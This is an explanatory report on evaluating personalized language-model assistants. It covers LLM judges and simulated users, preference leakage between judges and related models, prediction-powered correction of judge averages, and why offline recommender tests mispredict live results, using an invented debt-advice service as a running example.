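Simulated users were poor guides to individual participants in PRISM-X, but research on personalization relies heavily on such stand-ins. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 papers on personalization from the 2025 meeting of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. All 31 tested their methods offline, 18 of them on synthetic users and 17 with LLM judges. Only two also ran studies with intended users.

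### How a judge stands in for a user

Evaluators usually give the judge a persona, which is a written profile of the user, along with a question and two responses, and ask which response this person would prefer. A simulated user gets the same kind of persona but also writes the person's side of the conversation, so an unrealistic persona affects the responses as well as the verdict.

The judge's accuracy depends on how much the persona reveals. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, point out that knowing someone is a doctor tells you little about which drinks they like. They gave GPT-4 a PRISM participant's persona and asked which of two responses the participant had preferred. It was right 73% of the time with the full persona, and about 60% with only the participant's location, ethnicity or education. GPT-4 may get some of that 60% by picking responses that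 people in general prefer.

Personas can also be wrong. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* reports a test in which a language model listed lasting facts about users from their conversations and three annotators checked the list. The annotators questioned an additional 22% of these facts when the conversations came from real people rather than synthetic datasets. Over half of the questionable facts were overgeneralizations, such as concluding from one translation request that someone "is learning French".

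Invented personas tend to be too alike. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026) compared profiles that a model had invented with profiles it had extracted from people's Bluesky posts. The entropy of country of birth, which is higher when a group is more mixed, was 0.9 in the invented profiles, 3.6 in the extracted ones and 4.3 among PRISM's participants. A test on users as similar as the invented ones would contain little of the disagreement that personalization is meant to handle. The invented profiles came from a deliberately simple prompt, however, so better generators may produce more variety.

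### How the judge and the model become related

A judge is circular when it gets its idea of a good answer, or of the user, from the same place as the model it grades. This can happen in four ways:

- The judge wrote the model's training data.
- The judge belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the training data.
- The developers already use the judge to filter or rank the system's answers.
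- The judge sees the same profile as the model.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured the effects of shared training data and shared family. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs, with the models that had written the training data as judges. For each student, they calculated

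excess = (own judge's win rate − average win rate) / average win rate

where the average is over the two judges related to the pair. The leakage score is the mean of the two students' excesses. If each judge prefers its own student 60% of the time and the other judge prefers that student 40% of the time, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

The table shows the scores for students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, averaged over two benchmarks.

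| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, then given new prompts | 22.3% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, then given the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect did not appear in every pair. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judged each other's students, the scores were close to zero. But the score only measures how far two judges disagree. A score of zero could mean that neither judge favours its own student or that both favour the same kinds of output, and a high score does not show which judge is wrong.

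Li, Sun and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on pairs of responses that people had already judged. In each pair, one response came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. Compared with the human labels, GPT-4's rate of wrongly choosing that model's response was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting it. Changing the judge's prompt did not help, but adjusting its scores with a held-out set reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

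Style causes part of the leakage. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. A small classifier could tell three students apart 82% of the time, but the judges were no better than chance at recognizing their own students' work, so an evaluator can't rule out leakage by asking the judge whether an answer looks familiar.

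Leakage is probably a bigger problem for personalization than for most tasks, because it was worse on subjective questions, such as writing, than on mathematics. It also depended on how the model learned from the judge. The leakage score was 23.6% after training on the judge's own answers, 5.2% after training on its choices between other models' answers, and −2.7% with four of its answers in the prompt. This kind of leakage is therefore a smaller risk for a service that only puts profiles in a prompt than for one that fine-tunes on synthetic answers.

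Using the judge inside the system causes a different problem. Suppose the hypothetical debt assistant drafts 16 answers to each question and sends the client the one that a judge scores highest. The winner's score is partly luck, as it is when a developer picks the best-scoring of twenty versions. If the same judge then evaluates the assistant, it will repeat its errors, and the assistant will appear to have improved even if all the drafts were equally good.

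Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, describes how this can mislead a whole field. Researchers show that a judge agrees with people about existing systems. Developers then build the judge into new systems, and researchers keep using it to evaluate them. The original agreement no longer applies, because the new systems, unlike the old ones, have access to the judge's preferences. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) provides some direct evidence of bias in search, finding that LLM judges significantly favoured rankings produced by LLMs.

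A panel of LLM judges offers only temporary protection, since developers can build the panel into the system too. Dietz argues that human judgement is different because developers can't embed it in a system as a reusable component, as they can a panel. This argument is weaker for personalization, because a model fit to clients' ratings contains a reusable imitation of their judgement, including their bias. Fresh ratings from clients remove the circularity that comes from the judge but not that in the ratings themselves.

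The remaining problem arises when the judge and the assistant use the same profile, even if the two models are unrelated. If a summarizer wrongly records that a client wants reassurance, the assistant will reassure the client and the judge will reward it for doing so. The judge has checked only that the assistant followed the profile, and a better rubric does not fix that. The University of New Hampshire's *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* warns of a similar overlap in instructions, since the prompt for judging an answer often closely mirrors the prompt for writing it.

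Balepur and colleagues saw signs of the problem in MyScholarQA, a tool that infers researchers' interests from papers they choose, proposes ways to tailor a report to those interests, and writes the report. Judges shown a synthetic user's profile picked the tailored proposals over generic ones 91–95% of the time, but five real users in a pilot study liked the two kinds about equally. The pilot was tiny and used an earlier version of the tool, so the contrast is only suggestive.

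### Whose judgement the judge has to match

Researchers often defend an LLM judge by reporting that it agrees with humans. Those humans may be the users themselves, or strangers who read about the users and, like the judge, have to guess what the users would prefer.

Dong, Hu and Collier compared GPT-4 with human judges on 300 cases from a survey of Americans' opinions, where the right answer was the one the respondent had given. Three crowd workers read each respondent's profile and guessed the answer. Their majority verdict was right 63.3% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time. A judge that always agreed with the crowd workers' majority would therefore be wrong about the user in more than a third of cases.

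The same study found that researchers could improve the judge by asking GPT-4 how certain it was, since its most confident answers were much more accurate.

| Dataset | Cases with certainty of at least 80 out of 100 | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 12% | 91% | 70% |
| Opinion survey | 16% | 80% | 60% |

These gains are real because accuracy was measured against the users' own answers, but GPT-3.5 was no more accurate on the survey when it was confident. The confident cases are also unlikely to be typical, since they probably involve people whose profiles make their preferences obvious. A good result for them is therefore weak evidence about anyone else. The debt-advice service could let the judge decide the cases where the judge is confident and ask clients about the others, but it would still have to include the others in the average.

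Li, Zhong and Kamalloo report a higher figure. They fine-tuned small models on their extracted profiles and tested them on URS Bench, a collection of questions from real users. Nine computer-science graduate students gave 419 judgements on pairs of responses, and the LLM judge matched their majority verdict 90% of the time. This is good evidence that the judge can apply a profile the way an educated outsider would. But the profiles came from Bluesky and the questions came from other people, so there was no user whose preferences could be compared with the verdicts of the students or the judge.

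The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, had also extracted the profiles and written the training answers. This overlap matters most when comparing the fine-tuned models with untrained ones, since only the fine-tuned models had learned from the judge's answers. It matters less when comparing extracted profiles with made-up ones, because the same model wrote the training answers for both. A second judge, from the Qwen family, ranked the models almost identically, but three of the five models were from that family too.

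The study's tests on real people's choices provide more independent evidence, but the results are mixed. Extracted profiles predicted people's choices of films, books and news better than made-up ones in 13 of 15 comparisons. They usually did worse on music. They had no clear advantage on PRISM, perhaps because the researchers had to reduce the profiles to categories such as age and birthplace.

### A low score against strangers

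*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* reaches a much less favourable conclusion about judges. Five models wrote a generic and a personalized response to each prompt. Three annotators and the same five models compared the responses on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the generic one) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalized one). The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized responses as equal to or worse than the generic ones.

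| Rater | Average rating | Correlation with annotators' average |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

All five judges overrated personalization. Llama's scores had the highest correlation but were also the most inflated, so a judge that ranks responses relatively well can still greatly overestimate how much personalization helps.

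These annotators were also strangers to the users. They read facts about users in a public chatbot dataset, then judged responses to prompts from a different dataset that those users hadn't written. The 54.6% therefore shows only that outsiders often saw no benefit. The users themselves might have seen more benefit or less.

The low correlations are also less damning than they look, because the annotators barely agreed with one another. The average correlation between two of them was r = 0.325. If all annotators are equally reliable, a fourth person's ratings would have a correlation with the average of the first three of about

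3r / √(3 + 6r) ≈ 0.44

The best judge was not far behind, at 0.38. Much of the problem seems to be that outsiders of any kind find it hard to tell what a user would like.

The study identifies one specific fault in the judges: several of them gave higher ratings to responses that mentioned a user's attributes, while the annotators rated responses about the same with or without such mentions. A response can include a phrase such as "Given your interest in machine learning" even when the rest of the answer is no different. The models that mentioned attributes most often in their own writing also tended to reward mentions most when judging (a rank correlation of 0.90). Claude rarely mentioned attributes and rated responses that did 0.39 points lower. The strength of this pattern is uncertain because there were only five models, but it gives developers a good reason not to use a model to grade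 itself.

### What users noticed and judges missed

Balepur and colleagues asked the users themselves instead of strangers. They interviewed 21 computer-science researchers for 90 minutes each while the researchers used MyScholarQA with their own papers and questions. The participants were satisfied with 73% of what it produced.

Their complaints about the rest revealed nine common errors that 16 automatic measures had missed. Profiles used the wrong technical terms for a researcher's field, or applied something true of one paper to all of a researcher's work. Proposals were often so specific that they would have left out useful material, and reports were often too vague to be informative. The automatic measures tested for other things, such as whether the citations supported the text.

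The researchers then tested whether LLM judges could find these errors when told what to look for. For each type of error, they matched every output a user had disliked for that reason with two outputs the same user had liked, so always guessing "liked" would be right two thirds of the time. None of the four judges did significantly better than that, even when given definitions, examples and the same material the user had seen.

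The test was demanding because one of the two liked outputs was always the one most similar in style to the disliked one. There may also have been too few examples of some types of error to detect a modest advantage. The result casts serious doubt on whether a judge can predict a particular user's complaint, but a judge might still notice when one system is much worse than another.

Users also miss errors. MyScholarQA highlighted the parts of a report that carried out each of the user's requests. When it highlighted nothing for a request, some participants concluded that no relevant research existed, although the tool had failed. User satisfaction is the right reference for a judge that predicts satisfaction, but it doesn't show that a report was correct.

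### A benchmark checked against its own rubrics

Some benchmarks, including Personalized RewardBench, come with evidence that a good score predicts good results in use. The evidence for Personalized RewardBench depends on the same material as the benchmark. Ma and colleagues built the benchmark's pairs of answers from rubrics, which list what each user cares about.

To check that the scores mattered, they used each of six reward models to improve a small language model. In one version, the language model wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked the best. In the other, they trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B, then judged the resulting answers against the same rubrics.

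The check is partly independent of the benchmark, because the answers were new and the judge came from a different family from the Gemini model that wrote the benchmark. It can show whether a reward model that recognizes rubric-following answers also helps a model to write them. But an error in a rubric would affect both the benchmark and the check, so the check can't show whether the rubrics describe what users want.

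Human ratings do not solve this problem. The judge and human raters preferred the same answer in 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but the raters, like the judge, scored the answers against the rubrics. One answer in each pair was written to follow the rubric and the other to avoid it, so high agreement is unsurprising.

Even taken at face value, the check gives weak support. The rank correlation between benchmark scores and later performance was 0.26 when the reward model picked the best answer and 0.37 when it was used for training. Two earlier benchmarks had lower correlations, at most 0.14, but six models are too few to distinguish any of these figures from zero. The benchmark identified the reward model that performed best in both uses, but it gave its lowest score to the one that came second in both, so a developer who relied on it would have rejected a strong candidate.

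### Validating a judge and correcting its average

The debt-advice service can still use a judge to stretch a small number of client ratings further. A careful procedure would be:

1. **Ask the clients themselves.** The service picks clients at random and has each compare answers from the current assistants to a question of their own. Some clients judge a pair twice, so that the service can estimate the noise ceiling.
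2. **Measure agreement person by person.** The service calculates how often the judge agrees with each client, then averages over clients and looks for people it consistently gets wrong. It repeats this with no profile and with a similar client's profile. If the judge does equally well, it is measuring what people generally like.
3. **Reverse the order.** The judge sees each pair both ways round, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. The simulated users in PRISM-X show how strong a preference for the first answer can be.
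4. **Change the judge's family.** The judge should be unrelated to any model that wrote the profiles or training data, or that filters the assistant's answers. The service then repeats the evaluation with a judge from another family.
5. **Give the judge independent information.** This could be ratings that the assistant never saw, or a list by the service's advisers of what a sound answer must contain. Dietz recommends human-written material that a language model could not work out from the question alone.
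6. **Correct the judge's average** with the clients' own verdicts.

Agreement between judges from different model families should not reassure the service much, because the judges can share the same mistake. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, human annotators and models decided which facts about a user were relevant to a prompt. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.60 with one another but only 0.30 with the annotators. The models marked too many facts as relevant, 40–60% of them, compared with about 20% for each annotator.

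Statisticians call the correction in the last step prediction-powered inference. The evaluator uses cheap predictions for a large sample, then uses a small sample with real answers to estimate how far the predictions are off:

corrected average = judge's average on unlabelled pairs + (clients' average − judge's average on labelled pairs)

Suppose the service compares its personalized and pooled assistants on one question from each of 4,200 clients. It asks 200 randomly chosen clients which answer they prefer, and runs the judge on all 4,200 pairs of answers. The judge picks the personalized answer in 72% of the 4,000 pairs without client labels and 70% of the 200 pairs with them. The clients prefer it in only 60% of those 200 pairs, so the judge's rate is 10 points too high and the corrected rate is 72 + (60 − 70) = 62%.

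The margin of error depends on how often the judge and the client differ. Suppose they disagree on 32 of the 200 pairs: in 26 only the judge prefers the personalized answer, and in 6 only the client does. If each pair's difference is +1, 0 or −1, the variance of the differences is 32/200 − 0.10² = 0.15, and

standard error = √(0.72 × 0.28 / 4,000 + 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.028

| Method | Share preferring the personalized answer | 95% interval |
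|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72% | 71–73% |
| 200 clients alone | 60% | 53–67% |
| Corrected average | 62% | 56–68% |

Using the judge alone gives the narrowest interval but the wrong answer. With the correction, 200 client verdicts are about as informative as 300 would be without a judge. The correction doesn't remove the clients' own bias, so if they prefer reassurance to frankness, the corrected average will be biased toward reassurance.

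A judge this good may be hard to find. It agrees with clients on 84% of pairs, while GPT-4 reached 73% on PRISM. If the judge disagreed with clients on 60 pairs instead of 32, with the same averages, the standard error of the corrected average would be 3.9 points, compared with 3.5 points from using the 200 clients alone.

The service can avoid this by giving the judge less weight:

weighted average = clients' average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled pairs − judge's average on labelled pairs)

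Setting λ = 1 gives the full correction, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. For the less accurate judge, the best λ is about 0.36, which lowers the standard error to 3.2 points. The 200 client verdicts then give as precise an estimate as about 228 would without the judge, so the judge saves the service from asking about 28 more people.

The correction is valid only if the labelled clients are a random sample of the whole group and judge the same versions of the assistants. The service needs new client verdicts whenever it changes an assistant, because the judge's error may be larger for the new answers.

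## Why recommender scores on recorded data mispredict live results

Once the debt-advice service gives clients an assistant, it will record what they saw and how they responded. Testing the next version on these records would be much cheaper than testing it on people. Designers of recommender systems, which choose films, products or news stories for each user, have tested on recorded data for decades and have often found that the system that scored best was not the best one in use.

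Offline evaluation tests a recommender on recorded data, and online evaluation tests it on live users. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which more than 70% of published recommender studies relied on offline evaluation. The reasons are mostly practical. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2011) points out that live tests take a lot of engineering, may give users a worse experience, and are hard to replicate because results vary over time.

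### Clicks depend on what the old system showed

Most recommender data consists of records of what people did, such as clicking or buying. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, explain that the entry for each user and item is therefore usually either 1 or missing. A missing entry may mean that the user disliked the item or never saw it. The missing entries are also not random, because the recommender in use at the time chose which items to show based on what it predicted people would like.

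Suppose the website of the invented debt-advice service ends each page with a link to one of two guides, item A on budgeting or item B on negotiating with lenders. The log contains 1,000 showings of these links.

| | Showings | Clicks | Clicks per showing | Share of all clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 900 | 90 | 10% | 86% |
| Item B | 100 | 15 | 15% | 14% |

A common offline test measures how often a system's recommendation matches the item the user clicked. Here, the data was recorded under an old system that showed item A nine times as often as item B. A system that always recommends A matches 86% of the clicks, and one that always recommends B matches 14%, even though users clicked B more often when they saw it. Because the old system's choices affect which items get clicks, the test mostly rewards agreement with that system.

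Comparing clicks per showing solves the problem only if the old system chose between the guides at random. If it showed B mainly to clients who click on almost everything, the 15% may be due more to those clients than to the guide.

Offline tests favor popular items even when no recommender chose them. *Online and Offline Evaluations of Collaborative Filtering and Content Based Recommender Systems* (Elahi and Zirak, 2024), which draws on work with about 70 Iranian websites, notes that a landing page can give some items far more views than others. An algorithm that learns from those views will tend to recommend the same items, and an offline test on more views from the same site will credit it for doing so.

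### The feedback loop

If the service relies on the 86% and shows only A, next month's log will contain clicks on A and none on B. A system trained on that log will have no evidence for showing B, and a test on the same log will make A look like the right choice.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated this loop with 100 artificial users. Each user had a fixed true value for every item and knew most of that value. At each step, users multiplied each item's known value by an attention weight, which fell with each place down the list, and chose the item with the highest result. The second item had 57% of the first item's weight, and the tenth had 16%. Their choices therefore reflected both what they wanted and how the system ranked the items.

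The researchers compared several common recommendation methods with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on the true values. In one version of the simulation they trained each method once, and in the other they retrained it at every step on all the data so far. Retraining made users' choices more alike without a corresponding gain in the value users got. *T-RECS* (2021), which describes a toolkit for such simulations, summarizes the study as showing that behaviour became more uniform than it would have been with ideal recommendations. The users who lost the most value tended to be those whose choices had become most like other people's.

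The simulation shows how the loop can do harm, but how much depends on assumptions such as fixed preferences and the strength of the position effect. Its lesson for evaluation depends less on those assumptions. Chaney and colleagues warn that a test on held-out data from a recommender's users is biased toward similar recommenders. Holding out more of the same data would not help, because the old recommender influenced all of it.

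### Reweighting the log

If the service recorded how likely the old system was to show each item, it can correct for the old system's choices. The standard method is called inverse propensity weighting. It gives each recorded result a weight:

weight = new system's probability of showing the item / old system's probability of showing it

estimated clicks per showing = sum of the weights of all clicked showings / total number of showings

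Suppose the old system chose at random, showing A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and a proposed system would reverse these. Each click on A gets a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, and each click on B gets 0.9/0.1 = 9. The estimate is

(90 × 1/9 + 15 × 9) / 1,000 = (10 + 135) / 1,000 = 14.5%

The old system's rate was 10.5%, so the new one looks better, whereas the matching test would have ranked it far below the old one. The method works because the weights correct for how often the old system showed each item. If it showed an item a ninth as often as the new system would, each appearance in the log counts nine times. When the old system treats clients differently, the weight must use each system's probability of showing the item to that particular client.

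The correction fails when the old system never showed an item that the new one would show. Suppose the old system always showed A and got 100 clicks from 1,000 showings, while the new system would show A 10% of the time and B otherwise. Each click has a weight of 0.1/1, so the estimate for the new system is 10/1,000, or 1%. That estimate is correct only if nobody would ever click on B, and the evaluator can't tell from the output that anything is wrong.

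Rarely shown items cause a milder version of the same problem. In the original example, 135 of the 145 weighted clicks come from 15 real clicks, so a few more or fewer would change the result a lot. The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for a live test of the new system with 1,000 showings. The 95% interval runs from about 8% to 21%, which includes the old system's 10.5%. If the old system had shown B only 1% of the time, each click on B would have a weight of 90 and the standard error would be about 11 points.

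Evaluators often limit this variance by capping the weights. With a cap of 5, clicks on B contribute 75 instead of 135, and the estimate falls to 8.5%, which makes the better system look worse than the old one. This happens whenever a new system is better because it shows people things the old one seldom did, which is usually why it was built.

Dividing by the average capped weight corrects much of the error. The average here is (900 × 1/9 + 100 × 5)/1,000 = 0.6, and 8.5%/0.6 is about 14.2%. But *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) shows that this rescaling can mislead when a change affects one group of users more than others. In its example, a tenth of users are registered customers, worth 10 each under the current system, and the rest are worth 1 each. A new system raises the registered customers' value to 12, so the true average rises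 from 1.9 to 2.1. If capping removes 30% of the weight from registered customers and none from the others, the rescaled estimate is 1.8, which is below the current 1.9 and makes the improvement look like a loss.

### Studies that ran both kinds of test

Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2014), in *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch*, found that the strategy that scored best on recorded data did worst on the live site. Garcin's thesis, *Aggregating Information from the Crowd* (2014), gives the details. The team collected 227,831 clicks over three weeks from a Swiss news site that had no recommender at the time. They then replayed the clicks in order and checked whether a reader's next article was among three recommendations. Recommending the most popular stories did best, and recommending stories at random was right only about 1% of the time.

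The live test randomly assigned each visit to one of three methods: popular stories, random stories, or a "context tree", which predicts the next article from the sequence of articles the reader has already visited. The table shows the share of recommendations that readers clicked.

| Method | Visits of 3–5 articles | Visits of 6–10 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Context tree | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Random stories | 8.9% | 9.7% |
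| Most popular stories | under 7% | under 7% |

An old recommender can't have caused this reversal, because the site had none when the team recorded the log. Garcin attributes it to readers having already seen the popular stories elsewhere, for instance on the front page. The offline test gave credit for predicting what people would read anyway, while the live test gave credit only when readers clicked a recommendation. Access to 50 fresh stories may also have helped the random method in the live test. The offline test couldn't identify fresh stories because the log did not record which ones were fresh.

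Other studies agree that the rankings can differ, though not on how much. *A Comparative Analysis of Offline and Online Evaluations* found that offline and online results often contradicted each other for a research paper recommender. Rossetti, Stella and Zanker (2016), in *Contrasting offline and online results when evaluating recommendation algorithms*, concluded that the offline ranking "clearly contradicts" the online one. They used the same participants for both tests, so a difference between two groups of people could not explain the result. Peska and Vojtas (2020), in *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce*, describe the rankings in that 2016 study as similar, with some exceptions. Both descriptions could be fair, since even one exception matters if it concerns the algorithm a company would launch.

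Peska and Vojtas compared offline and live results for a recommender at a Czech travel agency. They scored 800 versions on recorded visits and chose 12, mostly ones with very good or very bad scores, for a month-long live test on 4,287 users. Versions that ranked tours well offline tended to get more clicks from users who had viewed only a few tours, but fewer from users who had viewed 16 or more. The researchers suspect that the experienced users had already seen the obvious suggestions.

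Even among newer users, the link was weak. For those who had viewed one to five tours, the rank correlation between live click rates and nDCG was about 0.35, calculated from the published figures. nDCG is a standard offline score that gives more credit for placing relevant items near the top. With 12 versions, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. The live ranking was also uncertain because it was based on only 928 clicks, or about 77 per version.

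Two of the versions had the same offline ranking score (0.21) but got clicks on 0.56% and 1.12% of their recommendations, the lowest and highest rates in the test. The version with the lower rate did not recommend tours the user had already viewed. On the news site, recommending familiar items seems to have been a mistake, but people choosing a holiday may want to return to one they are considering. An evaluator therefore can't fix offline scores with a general rule such as penalizing familiar items.

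In the largest comparison, Gilotte and colleagues used 39 past live tests of a commercial product recommender, with a few hundred billion recommendations in total. For each test, they used clicks from the group that saw the existing system to estimate how much better or worse the new system would do, then compared that estimate with the actual difference.

| Offline estimate | Correlation with live difference | Real improvements missed |
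|---|---|---|
| Capped weights | −0.15 | 64% |
| Capped, rescaled over all users | 0.24 | 33% |
| Capped, rescaled within groups of similar expected value | 0.36 | 28% |
| Capped, rescaled separately for each situation | 0.49 | 16% |

Better corrections clearly helped, but even a correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in live results. Some of the rest is noise in the live tests, which no offline method could predict. But the conditions were favourable, because the system recorded its probabilities and the offline data came from the same period as the live results. A company using last year's log would also have to deal with changes in its products and customers.

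Uncapped weights were useless here because the recommender chose whole ranked lists of products. In one test, the cap had to be below 100 to keep the variance acceptable, but above 10²³ to guarantee a small enough bias.

### When offline scores did predict live ones

Offline testing has sometimes predicted live results. Peska and Vojtas report that in the 2017 RecSys Challenge, a job recommendation competition, most teams that did well on recorded data also did well in the live round.

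In *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics* (2015), Maksai, Garcin and Faltings returned to the Swiss news site and tried to predict live click rates from a combination of offline measures: accuracy, diversity (how much the recommendations vary), coverage (how much of the catalogue the system recommends) and serendipity (whether recommendations are unexpected and useful). They fitted a formula to one stretch of live data and tested it on the next. The table shows the typical error in hundredths of a percentage point and includes results from Le Point, a French news site.

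| Prediction based on | Swiss site | Le Point |
|---|---|---|
| A constant click rate | 4.58 | 10.01 |
| Accuracy alone | 5.04 | 5.38 |
| All four measures | 2.03 | 2.35 |

On the Swiss site, accuracy alone predicted click rates worse than assuming they never changed, while the combination more than halved the error. However, the researchers needed live clicks to fit the formula, and the best weights differed between sites and algorithms. The method can reduce the number of live tests, for example when choosing settings for an algorithm already in use, but anything new still needs a first live test.

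A site can make its log trustworthy more simply by showing items at random for a while, as in the method proposed by Li, Chu and colleagues. To test a new system, the evaluator keeps only the occasions when the random choice matched what the new system would have chosen. The clicks on those occasions are a fair sample of how people would respond to the new system.

The method leaves most of the log unused. When Maksai and colleagues applied it to single recommendations from about 200 candidates, they could keep only 266 of 55,587 events. The predicted click rates still followed the real ones fairly closely. But about 7.9 million ordered lists of three can be made from that many candidates, so a log of 55,587 events would probably not contain a single match.

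Peska and Vojtas suggest that offline scores may be less misleading on sites with few products and good search tools, because people can find items that the recommender never showed them. That is plausible, but their own mixed results show that these conditions are not enough to make offline scores reliable.

### Four common flaws

Some offline tests are misleading even as offline tests. Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, describe four mistakes that researchers often copy from earlier papers:

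1. **Using data that does not fit the task.** Researchers often test whether a system can predict the next item in a sequence on datasets of ratings, although people may rate things long after using them. In the film dataset MovieLens 10M, 27% of events share a timestamp with another event by the same user. The file lists such events by item number, which creates sequences that never happened. A model that could learn sequences did much better there than one that couldn't, partly by learning the order of the file.
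2. **Filtering the data heavily and then making general claims.** A test restricted to users with more than 200 events says little about newcomers. Trimming the training data can also change the winner. A neural model beat a simpler method by 5.7% when both had the full training data, but did 29.6% worse when both had only the last 14 days.
3. **Letting information leak back in time.** Many researchers hold out each user's last event. Since users stop at different times, the model trains on some events that happened after the ones it is tested on, and learns about trends it could not have known about in use.
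4. **Ranking the right item against a few random wrong ones.** An item that a system ranks 1,490th out of 10,000 has a better than 90% chance of reaching the top 20 when its only competitors are 100 random items. On one shopping dataset, this shortcut turned a 49.5% lead in first-place accuracy into a 1.6% deficit.

Researchers can easily avoid all four. Ranking the full catalogue of 172,756 items for nearly 900,000 test cases took Hidasi and Czapp less than four minutes on one graphics processor. Avoiding them makes an offline comparison a sound test of how well models predict recorded clicks, but the old system will still have influenced those clicks. Hidasi and Czapp say only that the ability to predict behaviour "loosely correlates" with live performance.

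### From lists of items to free text

Preference labels tell us more than clicks about the rejected option, because an annotator who compares two answers has normally read both, whereas a user may never have seen an item they didn't click. But the labels still cover only answers that some model wrote. For example, PRISM's answers had a 50-word limit, so a reward model could predict PRISM's held-out labels well and still misjudge a 300-word answer.

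Tests that compare a new answer with a stored one have the same problem as matching recorded clicks. If the debt service scores its assistant by how closely its wording resembles answers that clients rated highly, a better answer that the old assistant never gave will score badly. Benchmarks such as Personalized RewardBench include one deliberately unsuitable answer in each pair, so they also share the weakness of tests that rank the right item against easy wrong ones.

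The same feedback loop can also affect a personalized assistant. Suppose the assistant learns from its first labels to reassure clients, and the service keeps collecting ratings of whatever the assistant writes. Soon nearly every comparison will be between two reassuring answers, so clients who would have preferred a frank one will rarely be able to show it. Unlike shared bias, this problem can make the data misleading even when the clients' judgement is good.

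Reweighting is much harder with text because two answers are almost never identical. If an evaluator kept only the cases where the old assistant wrote exactly what the new one would have written, almost no data would remain. Weights can be calculated in principle, since a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) and the probability of an answer is the product of these. But multiplying also compounds small differences between the models, so a few answers would dominate the estimate. If the new model makes every token of a 100-token answer 5% more likely than the old model did, the weight is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, while making every token 5% less likely gives a weight of about 0.006. The problem is worse for typical advice, which runs to several hundred tokens.

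The method remains practical when the system chooses from a short list before it writes anything. The debt-advice service could have two instructions for its assistant, one to start with reassurance and the other to start with the most urgent risk. If the service picks between them at random and records the probabilities, it can treat them like items A and B and estimate how a new rule for choosing would perform. The estimate holds only while the model and the instructions stay the same, since a new model would write different answers under both.

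Random choice means that some clients will get the version that turns out to be worse. The service's advisers should therefore approve both instructions first, and should not let the assistant choose where one opening is clearly unsafe, such as reassurance for a client who is about to lose their home. The log will then contain no evidence about reassuring those clients, and weighting cannot supply it. For everyone else, even a small share of random choices would give the service records for comparing later rules, provided that the outcome it records, whether clicks, ratings or repayment plans, is worth increasing.

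## Live tests and the choice of what to count

An A/B test assigns users at random to one of two versions and compares the results. If the debt-advice service tests a new assistant this way, the two groups of clients are alike on average and react to answers they received, so the old system's choices can no longer distort the comparison. But random assignment does not ensure that the reaction is worth counting. If the service trained the assistant to earn thumbs-up ratings and then counts them in the test, the result will mainly show that the training worked.

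Circularity can return even if no model trains on the metric. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. They estimate that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. A company that runs that many tests and keeps whatever raises clicks is optimizing for clicks, even if its staff choose which changes to keep.

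### What Twitter's ranking amplified

In Twitter's own A/B tests, people spent more time on the site when it ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and retweets, than when it showed the newest first. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied the ranking's other effects in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants answered questions about these tweets in random order. Some took part more than once, which gave 1,730 sets of answers.

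The researchers registered 26 outcomes in advance, so they could not pick the most striking ones afterwards. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the newest ones on some of these outcomes.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
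| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

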